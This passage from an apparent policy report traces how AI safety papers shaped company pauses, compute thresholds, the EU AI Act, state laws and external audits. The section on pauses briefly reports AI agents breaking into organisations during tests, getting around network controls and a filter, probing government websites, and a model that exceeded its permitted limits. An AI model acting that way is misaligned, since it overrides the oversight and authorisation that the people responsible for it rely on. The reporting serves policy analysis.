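| Announced 31 August | Anthropic: outside cyber evaluations, and for several weeks some higher-risk training | Incidents: its models had broken into real organisations during tests |
| Late September | OpenAI: other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | An incident: an agent in training had got around network controls |
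| Reported 28 September | OpenAI: the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests of the model's behaviour |

The first row is the clearest case of a company acting on a threshold in its framework. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 1 September it declared that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level, and two days later it began releasing the model, with the most powerful cyber capabilities restricted to a small group of testers. In the frontier-regulation paper's terms, OpenAI treated Astra as a model with some severe risks and some safe uses. That may have been the right judgement, but OpenAI wanted to sell the model and also decided whether its safeguards were good enough.

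Most of the other pauses followed incidents, whereas the papers called for tests that would reveal problems beforehand. OpenAI attributed the September pause to an agent that got past a filter on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier cases in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites.

OpenAI's reported decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is closer to what Shevlane and colleagues had in mind. According to the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI shelved the model because it did not reliably stay within the limits of what it had permission to do. In effect, an alignment evaluation prevented a release, but the decision did not depend on a published capability threshold. OpenAI's 2025 framework had thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyber offence and AI self-improvement, but none for staying within authorised limits.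 A company can act on a test without such a threshold, but outsiders then cannot predict when it will do so, or object when it doesn't.

OpenAI has since moved to GPT-6.2 Astra. In November, it announced stricter checks to address the behaviour that had caused trouble in the summer and autumn. The older capability thresholds had largely missed this behaviour.

The pauses count as partial adoption of the extreme-risks paper's advice. Those that followed incidents get the influence grade "independent origin", because many industries ordinarily stop work after an accident. The Critical threshold and the shelved release get the grade "timing only".

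### Proposals that no framework took up

The frontier-regulation paper suggests avoiding large jumps in capability between one model and the next. A standard could limit the computing power for a new model to some multiple of what was used for the largest model "known to be safe", adjusted for more efficient algorithms. Developers would then meet new dangers in smaller steps. No company framework contains such a limit. Anthropic's original policy called for new tests whenever the effective computing power behind a model had grown fourfold, and Naver's framework calls for them every three months or after a sixfold gain in performance. These rules determine when a company must test, but they don't limit how much capability can increase between models. A cap would be commercially unattractive, because a large improvement is the main reason customers switch to a new model.

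The frameworks also leave out the extreme-risks paper's idea that a risky training run might need approval from an outside auditor or a regulator. OpenAI's board can overrule its management, and Anthropic consults a separate trust, but both bodies are part of the companies' own governance. The institute's reviewers could not tell who besides executives had the power to halt a release at Google DeepMind.

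Anderljung and colleagues wanted standardised protocols, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each defined its own scale, so one company's framework may stop a model that another's would allow.

For a while, one framework included deletion, the most drastic response in the paper. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy said the company would delete a model's weights if it could not protect them adequately, even with interim measures.

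## Compute thresholds and reports to government

A government cannot check whether a company follows its own safety policy unless officials know the company is training a powerful model. Developers can keep a training run secret for months, but the run needs thousands of specialised chips, and officials can count chips much more easily than they can predict what a model will be able to do.

The 2018 malicious-use report raised the question of when it might be feasible and appropriate to monitor AI hardware and other inputs, as governments already did with fissile material and chemical plants. It proposed no threshold or reporting duty.

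Two years later, the verifiable-claims report addressed the lack of a common standard for measuring the computing power behind AI companies' projects. Without one, outsiders could not easily compare or check the figures companies gave. Recommendation 9 proposed measuring a single project's computing power in detail.

### The example in Appendix A

In Appendix A of the frontier-regulation paper, Anderljung and colleagues considered how a regulator could tell, before training starts, which planned models might be dangerous. They knew of no rigorous method and wrote that they had no "definite recommendation". One simple option they gave was to cover any foundation model trained with more than some amount of computation, "for example, 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP".

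The paper gives several reasons for basing thresholds on training computation. Models trained with more computation tend to have broader and deeper capabilities. The measure is simple and objective, and developers know the figure in advance because they plan large training runs carefully. Since computing power is expensive, a company above the threshold can probably afford to comply with the rules. The paper estimates that 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would cost "nearly or more than $100 million" in computing alone.

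The appendix also suggests that regulators could begin by exempting every model below 10<sup>26</sup>, so that academics and small developers would not have to wonder whether the rules applied to them. The authors expected any definition to cover some harmless models too.

They saw two ways around a fixed threshold. First, better algorithms make models more capable for the same amount of computation, so models below the threshold become more likely to be dangerous each year. They suggested lowering the threshold by a formula linked to new models' benchmark results, much as some dollar amounts in US law rise with inflation. Second, someone could take an open model from just below the threshold and train it further. Regulators might therefore set minimal requirements for openly releasing models that used ten or a hundred times less computation than the threshold.

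The alternative to a compute threshold was to compare each new model with the most capable models already shown to be safe. This would narrow the rules as regulators learned more. But a new algorithm or better data could make a model riskier without making it larger, and regulators would need sensitive technical information to detect the change.

The figure in the paper's appendix almost certainly dates from July 2023, before the 2023 US order. The paper's November version lists government efforts to get information about AI but doesn't mention the order, although the order's reporting duty would have been the obvious example. Anyone who took the figure from the order would very likely have mentioned the order too.

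### What the numbers mean

The usual estimate of the computation in a training run is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes in training. For each token, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes a prediction, and in about four more operations when the training algorithm calculates how to adjust the model.

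A common rule of thumb is that a developer gets the best model for a given amount of computation by training it on about 20 tokens per parameter. The formula then becomes C ≈ 120 × N<sup>2</sup>, which gives the two "balanced" models in this table. The other rows use the developers' published figures.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 3.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
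| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion in use for each token | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Balanced model at 10<sup>25</sup> | 289 billion | 5.8 trillion | 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Balanced model at 10<sup>26</sup> | 913 billion | 18.3 trillion | 10<sup>26</sup> |

A developer with ten times as much computation can train a model with only about three times as many parameters, on about three times as much text.

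The paper's cost estimate also looks reasonable. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at the precision developers typically used for training. If it runs at 40% of that speed and costs $2 an hour to rent, 10<sup>26</sup> operations cost about $140 million.

Efficiency gains quickly change which capabilities a fixed threshold covers. If better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given level of capability by a factor of g each year, a level that once took 10<sup>26</sup> operations takes 10<sup>26</sup> / g<sup>t</sup> after t years. If g is 3, which is close to published estimates for language models, the figure drops to 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> after one year, 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> after two and 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> after three. Even if g is only 2, it drops to 1.25 × 10<sup>25</sup> after three years.

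Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the amount of computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. In April 2024, it counted two models from 2020 trained with more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and more than 40 from 2023. It suggested that monitoring thresholds might therefore need to rise, whereas Anderljung and colleagues had suggested lowering them.

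A fixed compute threshold eventually fails for either of two purposes, and whether to lower or raise it depends on which one the regulator has. A regulator who wants to catch every model with a particular dangerous capability has to lower the threshold as algorithms improve, while one who wants to watch only the few leading developers has to raise it as everyone uses more computation.

### What the 2023 US order required

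Section 4.2 of the order told the Commerce Department to collect information from companies that were developing potential dual-use foundation models, or showed an intention to. According to the text in the Federal Register (2023), the US government's official journal, these companies had to report on:

- training that was under way or planned, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers
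- who owned and held the model weights, and how they protected them
- their red-team tests and safety measures.

Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. The order set temporary thresholds, which Commerce was to replace and then update regularly:

| What the rule covered | Temporary threshold |
|---|---|
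| Models in general | More than 10<sup>26</sup> integer or floating-point operations in training |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10<sup>23</sup> operations |
| Computing clusters | Machines in one data centre, with links faster than 100 gigabits a second and a theoretical maximum of 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second |

The cluster threshold identified sites that could train a reportable model within about a month. A cluster at the threshold would need 10<sup>6</sup> seconds, or under 12 days, to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations at its theoretical maximum speed, and 29 days at a more realistic 40% of that speed. In 2023, reaching the threshold took roughly 100,000 H100s. The same chips run about twice as fast at lower precision, and the order did not specify which precision to count.

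The order also told Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to pass on the same information, so that customers could not avoid the rule by using a middleman.

The cloud rules relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict foreign transactions during a declared emergency. The reporting requirements for developers and cluster owners relied on the Defense Production Act. Critics objected that Congress had written that act to secure military supplies, not to regulate AI.

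Commerce later answered that the act allows the government to collect information about the industries that support national defence. It said that makers of aircraft, tanks, spy satellites and security software were already using AI, so the government needed to know whether American companies could supply reliable models that were hard to sabotage. This argument works well for models that the armed forces might buy, but less well for collecting the results of biological weapons tests on a consumer chatbot. Commerce argued, however, that the country also had to prepare for enemies who used such models.

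### Whether the figure came from the paper

The 10<sup>26</sup> figure appeared in the paper almost four months before Biden signed the order, and the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model closely matches the paper's wording on one dangerous capability. Alstott of RAND, who reportedly helped draft section 4 of the order, had also used 10<sup>26</sup> in his September testimony, though he wanted it to trigger protection against theft. Somebody working on the order had very probably seen the number in the paper or heard it from someone who had.

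The number itself is weak evidence, however, because drafters who wanted a power of ten had few to choose from. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took roughly 1 to 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, so a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> would have covered a model already on sale. A threshold of 10<sup>27</sup> might not have applied to anything for years. Anyone who wanted to cover the next generation of models but not the current one would probably have chosen 10<sup>26</sup>.

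Other details of section 4.2 did not come from the paper. The paper measures computation in FLOP, while the order counts "integer or floating-point operations", so a developer cannot avoid the rule by training with whole-number arithmetic. The order also sets thresholds for computing clusters and specialised biology models. The paper has no cluster threshold, and it deliberately left specialised biology models out of its definition of frontier AI because its authors thought more targeted rules would suit them better.

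The influence grade for the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold is therefore "timing only". The duty to report training runs and clusters originated independently of the paper, since Matheny had proposed it to the Senate in April 2023. The malicious-use report came well before Matheny's testimony, but it contained only a question about whether such monitoring might be appropriate, so its grade is also "timing only".

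### From a survey to revocation

Commerce had 90 days to start collecting reports. On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. Companies replied, but the law keeps their answers confidential, and Commerce did not say how many it received.

On 11 September 2024, Commerce proposed a permanent reporting system in the Federal Register (2024). Every quarter, companies would email Commerce a list of any large training runs or clusters they planned for the next six months. Commerce would reply with detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company with no further plans could stop reporting after confirming this for seven quarters in a row.

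The proposal kept 10<sup>26</sup> as the threshold for models but changed the rules for counting and for clusters:

- A multiplication followed by an addition counted as two operations. Without this rule, two companies could report figures for the same run that differed by a factor of two.
- Training included later stages such as fine-tuning.
- The networking threshold for clusters rose from 100 to 300 gigabits a second.
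- The machines no longer had to be in a single data centre, so a company could not avoid reporting by spreading a cluster over several buildings.
- Biology models would get a separate survey.

Commerce estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them wealthy technology companies. It expected the reports to take 5,000 hours a year in total. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months' work for one employee.

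Anderljung and colleagues had warned that reports about frontier models would themselves be worth stealing. They advised regulators to collect only what they clearly needed and share it with few people. Commerce called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to collect and store it.

The public had until 11 October 2024 to comment on the proposed rule. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before Commerce finalized the rule. The proposed rules for cloud companies never took effect either. The order produced one confirmed survey of developers but no permanent reporting system. The revocation left in place the older order that gave Commerce its powers under the Defense Production Act, so a later president could restart the surveys without a new law.

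### Did any model cross the line?

At first, the order's threshold applied to few, if any, models, though people often say it never applied to any. In July 2024, Schuett and colleagues wrote that the reporting duty covered systems "more advanced than any that exist today". Two months later, the Commerce Department wrote in its proposal that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use".

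Epoch AI's estimates suggest that this changed shortly before Trump revoked the order:

| Model | Announced or released | Estimated operations | When training took place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> | At least mostly before the order |
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | More than 10<sup>26</sup> | Main run finished in early January 2025, while the order was in force |
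| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup>, marked "speculative" | Unknown, possibly on both sides of the revocation |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | About 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | At least partly after the revocation |

Grok-3, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is the first model above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in Epoch AI's data. xAI released it four weeks after the order was revoked, but Musk had announced in early January that its main training run was complete. The common claim that no model crossed the threshold while the order was in force is therefore right about released models, but probably wrong about models in training. The reporting duty covered planned and ongoing training, so xAI should have told Commerce about Grok-3 long before its release. There is no public record of whether it did.

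OpenAI's GPT-4.5 may be a second case. Epoch AI groups it with Grok-3 as a "next-generation" model. OpenAI released it on 27 February 2025, so most of its training must have happened while the order was in force.

The claim also leaves out the lower threshold for biology. In June 2024, the American start-up EvolutionaryScale announced ESM3, a model for designing proteins, and said it had used more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train it, which is more than ten times that threshold. The company trained ESM3 on the structures and functions of proteins as well as their sequences, so a lawyer could dispute whether it was "primarily" a model of sequence data.

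Most developers do not publish their training compute, and outsiders can only estimate it. Epoch AI's estimate for Claude Opus 4 ranges from 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so nobody outside Anthropic can say with confidence whether the model crossed the threshold. A compute threshold therefore needs a duty to report.

### How the EU reached 10<sup>25</sup>

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no compute threshold, and neither did the European Parliament's version of June 2023, which put duties on the developers of all foundation models. That autumn, Spain, which chaired the negotiations among member states, suggested stricter duties for the most capable models. In November, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models and preferred codes of conduct. The December compromise placed light duties on most general-purpose models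 and heavier ones on those with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

The Commission explained afterwards that this threshold would cover GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. The negotiators wanted the rules to apply to existing models, which the American threshold excluded. The European rules also require developers to test models above the threshold and reduce their risks, in addition to the reporting that the American rules required.

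A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies plan their computing budgets in advance, so they may have to give notice before training ends. They can argue that a model poses no systemic risk despite meeting the threshold, but the Commission decides. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on its benchmark results, number of users and other criteria, and it can change the threshold without new legislation.

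The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 let developers estimate compute with the formula above or by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time. They allow an error of up to 30%. The guidelines and the American rule on multiplications and additions partly adopt the verifiable-claims report's recommendation on measurement, although the report recommended far more precision. The recommendation's influence grade is "timing only".

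The Act also partly adopts the frontier-regulation paper's approach. The Commission can adjust the threshold, but no formula lowers it automatically. The Act applies mainly to models that companies put on the EU market, while Anderljung and colleagues worried about models that a company might use only internally. The grade for influence is "timing only", because European negotiators could also have taken the idea of a compute threshold from the US order, which Biden signed less than six weeks before their agreement.

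### California and New York

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, an AI safety bill for models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

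A year later, he signed SB 53, which uses the same 10<sup>26</sup> threshold and counts later fine-tuning towards it. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. From 2027, the state's technology department will review the law's definitions every year and advise the legislature on changes.

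New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 combined a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations with one of $100 million in computing costs. After negotiations with the governor, the state replaced the cost threshold with California's revenue test and kept the compute threshold.

Two states' laws use the threshold from the 2023 US order, which is no longer in force. Like the order, they count "integer or floating-point operations". Because the threshold comes from the order, the paper's influence on the state laws is graded "independent origin", though it may have had an indirect effect through the order.

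### Objections to counting computation

When Commerce asked for comments on its proposed rule, the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, objected mainly that compute thresholds may miss high-performing models and that reporting could burden open-source projects (Omaar, 2024, *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*).

The first objection looked stronger after DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. In the company's own tests, the model performed about as well as leading American ones. By the formula above, training it used a third of the compute set as the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the American one.

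The second objection is less convincing. A project that spends $100 million on computing can afford to file reports, and Commerce did not expect the rule to affect any small organisation. The objection could matter more if the cost of 10<sup>26</sup> operations keeps falling and the threshold stays the same. If trends continue, Epoch AI expects around 30 notable models to exceed the threshold within a few years of Grok-3.

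Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes a pause in the rapid growth of pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage of training. Companies ran short of chips, and researchers found more efficient ways to turn computation into performance. Those who expect growth to resume see the chip shortage as temporary. An Epoch AI researcher told Transformer that a run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP would need at least 200,000 chips, which take time to accumulate.

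Lawmakers have partly dealt with this change by counting later stages of training. But none of these thresholds includes the computation a finished model uses to answer a question, even though a model often does better on hard problems when it can reason for longer. A developer can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, which may make the small model much more capable than its own training computation would suggest.

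Sara Hooker, a co-author of the frontier-regulation paper, became one of the best-known critics of compute thresholds. In a July 2024 essay, she argued that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain for fixed thresholds like 10<sup>25</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup>, and she expected them to fail. She preferred thresholds that change as the field does, combined with other measures of risk.

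Defenders of thresholds mostly accept that computation is a poor measure of danger. They want to use it as a first filter to decide which developers must report their plans and test their models, and then base stricter measures on the test results. DeepSeek-V3 is a problem even for this limited use, because a filter is useful only if it misses few dangerous models. The Commission's power to add models below the threshold partly addresses this, but somebody has to notice those models first.

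The 2026 US order uses cyber tests instead of computation to select models, according to the Congressional Research Service. Tests measure capability more directly and can identify a small but capable model. But officials can't test a model before it exists, so they lose the early warning that made computation attractive to Anderljung and colleagues.

Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the 2026 order as a broader intervention than Biden's 2023 order, even though the 2026 order is voluntary, because it calls for companies to provide access to the models themselves. But the 2023 order required companies to report their plans before training started, and the 2026 order did not restore that requirement.

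## Outside audits and rewards for finding flaws

Most of the rules described so far leave developers to test their own models and judge the results, sometimes with help from outsiders they invite. Shevlane and colleagues distinguish three kinds of checking: the developer runs its own tests, outside researchers get access to study the model, and an external auditor helps judge whether the model is safe to train or release. They consider the developer's own tests essential because its staff know the design and have the deepest access, but an independent auditor has no stake in the launch.

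### How the request grew

In 2020, the verifiable-claims report asked only for a task force. Its members would work out which uses of AI to audit first, how to protect companies' intellectual property, and how far to standardise a process that had to keep up with the technology. The report described four possible arrangements:

- an independent body with government-backed power to impose sanctions
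- several agencies within one government
- private expert organisations
- internal audits, with some of the results made public.

It did not choose between them, and it left open whether the audited companies, the largest firms in the industry or taxpayers should pay. It also mentioned a "regulatory market", in which a government sets the level of safety it wants and private bodies compete to design and carry out the oversight.

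The frontier-regulation paper focused more on the quality of audits. It called for auditors with the experience to draw out a new model's hidden abilities, and with enough access, time and money to test it thoroughly under realistic conditions. It warned that a shallow audit could create false confidence. It also recommended that results go to the public or a regulator, and that auditors be able to check changes to a model before they took effect.

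The extreme-risks paper recommended that governments make audits of models and risk assessments compulsory. It also suggested that if a release turned out to be unsafe, this could trigger an outside audit of how the company had made the decision to release.

No coalition appears to have set up the task force that the verifiable-claims report recommended in 2020. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage connects his new auditing institute to the report but doesn't mention a task force. The closest equivalent is the AI Evaluator Forum, which eight organisations, including METR, RAND and AVERI, founded in December 2025 to agree on shared standards. None of the founders is an AI developer, although the report recommended that developers take part. The recommendation counts as partly adopted, more than five years later. Brundage was the report's lead author, so AVERI's role in the forum continues his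 own work and isn't evidence that the report influenced others.

### Why companies' own assessments were not enough

The verifiable-claims report accepted that AI companies have good reasons for secrecy, such as protecting personal data and keeping dangerous systems from being copied. But a company can also cite these reasons to evade scrutiny. An auditor who sees the confidential material and publishes only a conclusion can resolve part of this conflict.

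*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds that people who have worked on a model together may stop questioning each other's assumptions, and that a safety team may come under pressure to approve a model in time for its launch. It cites the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The US aviation regulator had delegated so much of its work that Boeing certified 96% of the aircraft's parts itself. In internal surveys, 39% of the employees who were supposed to represent the regulator reported "undue pressure" from management.

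Financial auditing shows that hiring an outsider may not solve the problem. Before the energy company Enron collapsed, it paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen had a strong incentive to keep Enron happy, and some of its audits covered arrangements it had helped to design. *Frontier AI Auditing* concludes that there is a serious risk of rubber-stamping when auditors are paid by the company they audit. Insurers, regulators or an industry-wide levy could fund audits instead, but the paper recommends more research rather than a particular funding arrangement. The 2020 task force was supposed to study this question, which remains open.

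The 2026 paper favours private auditors under public supervision over government auditors, because governments struggle to match industry salaries and because government auditing could give one institution too much power over AI. The instruction to the US testing centre to stop publishing its evaluations lends some support to the second argument. But private auditors who depend on AI companies for work can also be pressured to keep quiet.

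### What an auditor needs to see

An auditor who can only type questions into a finished model will find some faults but cannot tell how the company trained it, whether an unreleased version is more dangerous, or who approved the launch. The 2026 paper divides access into four kinds:

| Access | What the auditor can examine |
|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's answers to the auditor's inputs |
| Grey-box | Also some of its workings, such as its written reasoning or the probabilities of different outputs |
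| White-box | Also its weights, architecture and all internal activity |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, source code, company records, and versions without safeguards |

Each of the first three includes the ones before it, while the last is separate. An auditor may need a version of the model without safeguards to test whether it can help with a cyberattack, and needs the company's records and interviews with its staff to find out whether the company would have noticed the problem.

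At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had only black-box access. They rarely got a model more than a few weeks before release, and sometimes had only days. Some companies let evaluators ask very few questions, or changed the model during testing, which made earlier results useless. Companies also often refused to promise not to train on the test questions.

The paper proposes four assurance levels, so that readers can tell how much an audit proves. At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they can rule out significant deception by the company. The paper counts METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks among the first audits at the lowest level. It recommends the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers, which would give auditors more confidential access and a broader view of the company. Nobody can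 yet carry out audits at the two highest levels.

On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss auditing whole organisations instead of individual models, because a model can pass every test and still cause harm if the company secures it badly or uses a riskier version internally. But organisational audits need more time and trust from the company, and few people are available to do them. The 2026 paper estimates that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety assessments of frontier AI.

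### Early government policies stopped short of audits

The 2023 US order required companies to report their own red-team results and directed NIST to start work on guidance for auditing AI capabilities, but it did not require any developer to hire an independent auditor. The adoption grade for mandatory external audits is therefore "none".

The British government's non-binding catalogue of safety practices encouraged companies to work with outside evaluators. The testing agreements from the Bletchley summit provided an outside check, but the testers were government institutes rather than independent auditors.

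The EU AI Act requires adversarial testing, and its recitals, the explanatory passages before the legal text, allow that testing to be internal or external. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. This power is closer to inspection than to a regular audit, because the Commission decides when to use it.

### The EU code's rule on external evaluators

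The code of practice of July 2025 goes further than the Act. A signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test its model for systemic risks, in addition to its own tests, before putting it on the market. It has two exceptions:

1. The developer can show that the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already gone through the process.
2. The developer searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, but could not appoint any.

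In the second case, the developer must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The exception is understandable while so few evaluators exist, but it gives a company that dislikes outside testing little reason to help the field grow. The company also makes its own decision about release, and an unfavourable evaluation is part of the evidence it considers but does not automatically stop the release.

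The developer chooses its evaluators. Assessment organisations now depend on philanthropy and payments from AI companies, and the code provides no other funding. After release, signatories must also give independent evaluators free access to the model for further testing. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed the code by January 2026.

The rule partly adopts the extreme-risks paper's recommendation. It covers tests of models more than audits of a developer's risk assessments, and the code is voluntary. The influence grade is "timing only", as for the code's other rules on testing.

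### AVERI

AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, is a US non-profit that Brundage co-founded in 2025 after leaving OpenAI, where he had worked on policy. He launched it on 15 January 2026, arguing that companies should not be "allowed to grade their own homework", as Fortune (2026) put it. The institute wants to write standards, build tools and run a few pilot audits, and does not plan to become a large auditing firm.

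Its most ambitious proposal is a body to oversee AI auditors. After the Enron scandal, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a non-profit that inspects financial auditors. An AI equivalent could pay better salaries than a government agency. It could also fine AI auditors or withdraw their accreditation for poor work, which nobody currently has the power to do.

AVERI had raised $7.5 million by its launch, according to The Decoder. Its funders include current and former employees of AI companies, but no executives, as well as Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and the AI Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in audits because insurers need information about risks. Brundage writes that no donor provides a majority of the money. Several AI developers have also offered AVERI free use of their models. AVERI's concerns about auditors'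 independence also apply to its own funding, though none of this shows that its proposals are biased.

### Illinois requires annual audits

California nearly required audits before Illinois did. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual independent audits. A draft of SB 53 would have required them from 2030, but legislators removed the clause before passing the bill.

On 6 July 2026, Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, despite the Trump administration's opposition to state AI laws. Its main duties apply to the same large developers as the main duties of California's SB 53. Each of these companies must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the auditor checks whether the company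 has complied with the law and whether its internal controls are good enough to ensure compliance.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor, which is the arrangement that failed at Enron. The law offers some protection. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer apart from its fee, and the fee cannot depend on the audit's result. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the law has detailed rules on competence and conflicts of interest. But an auditor who wants to be rehired still has a reason to be lenient.

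The audit report must explain every way the company fell short and recommend improvements. Within 30 days of receiving it, the company must publish a redacted version with a summary and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Only the attorney general can sue. Penalties for violations, including failing to have an audit, reach $1 million for the first and $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. For the leading developers it is a far smaller share, so they may worry more about publishing a bad report than about the fine.

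The audit also has a narrower purpose than the extreme-risks paper proposed. It checks compliance with the law, which requires a developer to write and follow its own safety framework, so a company with vague or lenient thresholds could follow them and pass. An auditor might discover that a company had ignored its own policy, which outsiders often cannot detect, but would not necessarily judge whether the policy was adequate or a model safe.

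SB 315 is still the strongest adoption of the request in the United States. The adoption is partial because the audits cover compliance more than models, and they have not yet begun. The influence grade is "timing only".

### California's two bills

SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, would have had the attorney general approve private bodies that set safety standards and certify AI systems against them. Developers who volunteered for certification would have received some protection in lawsuits over injuries or property damage, but they could have lost that protection if the body withdrew its certificate.

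The bill's approach is very close to the regulatory market in the verifiable-claims report, but that idea came from earlier work, so the influence grade is "independent origin". The bill's weakness was that bodies might compete for customers by being lenient, while injured people would find it harder to win compensation. Supporters could answer that the state would be able to withdraw its approval from a lax body.

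AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol in a public register and let people report misconduct there. It would not have required developers to have an audit, so whoever wanted one would still have chosen the auditor, paid for the audit and decided what it covered. Davis Wright Tremaine noted in July 2026 that neither California nor New York required independent audits.

### The accord and the embedded evaluators

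The voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026 brought audits into federal policy. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The companies are to police themselves, so each presumably hires its own auditor to examine its controls. Trump said he would appoint somebody to oversee the accord, but it sets no legal penalty for a company that fails an audit or never has one.

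Earlier that month, on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow the pace of development. He also committed Anthropic to embedding third-party evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. Evaluators who work inside a developer could follow its training and decisions over months, which would address many of the complaints about short, black-box tests. They could also become too close to the people they are checking, especially if the company selects them and can end the arrangement. Breaking the pledges carries no legal penalty, and an evaluator's objection does not by itself stop a model.

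Both promises partly adopt the 2023 papers' recommendations on outside scrutiny, and the papers' influence is graded "timing only". The promises followed a summer of break-ins by the companies' own agents, which is a more immediate explanation than papers from three years earlier.

### Bounties for bias and safety flaws

An auditor examines what a contract or law specifies, but a bounty programme pays anyone who finds a problem, so it may reveal harms that neither the company nor an auditor thought to look for. Software companies had paid bounties for security bugs for years when the verifiable-claims report proposed that AI developers try them for bias and safety problems.

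The report noted that people who found bias in AI products often had to complain on social media or go to the press. A few months later, in autumn 2020, Twitter users complained that the company's algorithm for cropping photographs seemed to favour white faces. Twitter's own study found small differences in favour of white people and women, and in May 2021 the company largely stopped using automatic cropping.

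That summer it ran a bias bounty at the DEF CON hacking conference. Entrants received the cropping model and its code and had about a week to demonstrate a harm. Judges scored entries on the type of harm, its severity, the number of people affected, and the quality of the evidence. This scoring was one way to price problems of very different severity, a question raised in the report, although the first prize was only $3,500.

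Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student in Switzerland, won the contest by generating artificial faces and altering them until the algorithm rated them as more important. The altered faces tended to look younger, slimmer, lighter-skinned and more stereotypically feminine. The second-place team found that the algorithm could crop out older and disabled people, and the third-place entry showed that it favored English text over Arabic. Twitter had studied race and gender itself, but the contest found other biases that its staff had not reported. The team that ran the contest lost most of its staff after Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022.

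Later company programmes paid much more, but mostly for other kinds of flaws. OpenAI's 2023 bounty offered up to $20,000 for security bugs and excluded attempts to make a model say harmful things. The company argued that such problems were rarely separate bugs that engineers could fix. The verifiable-claims report, whose lead author worked at OpenAI, had already suggested paying for some flaws even without a ready fix, because accurate warnings are useful to customers.

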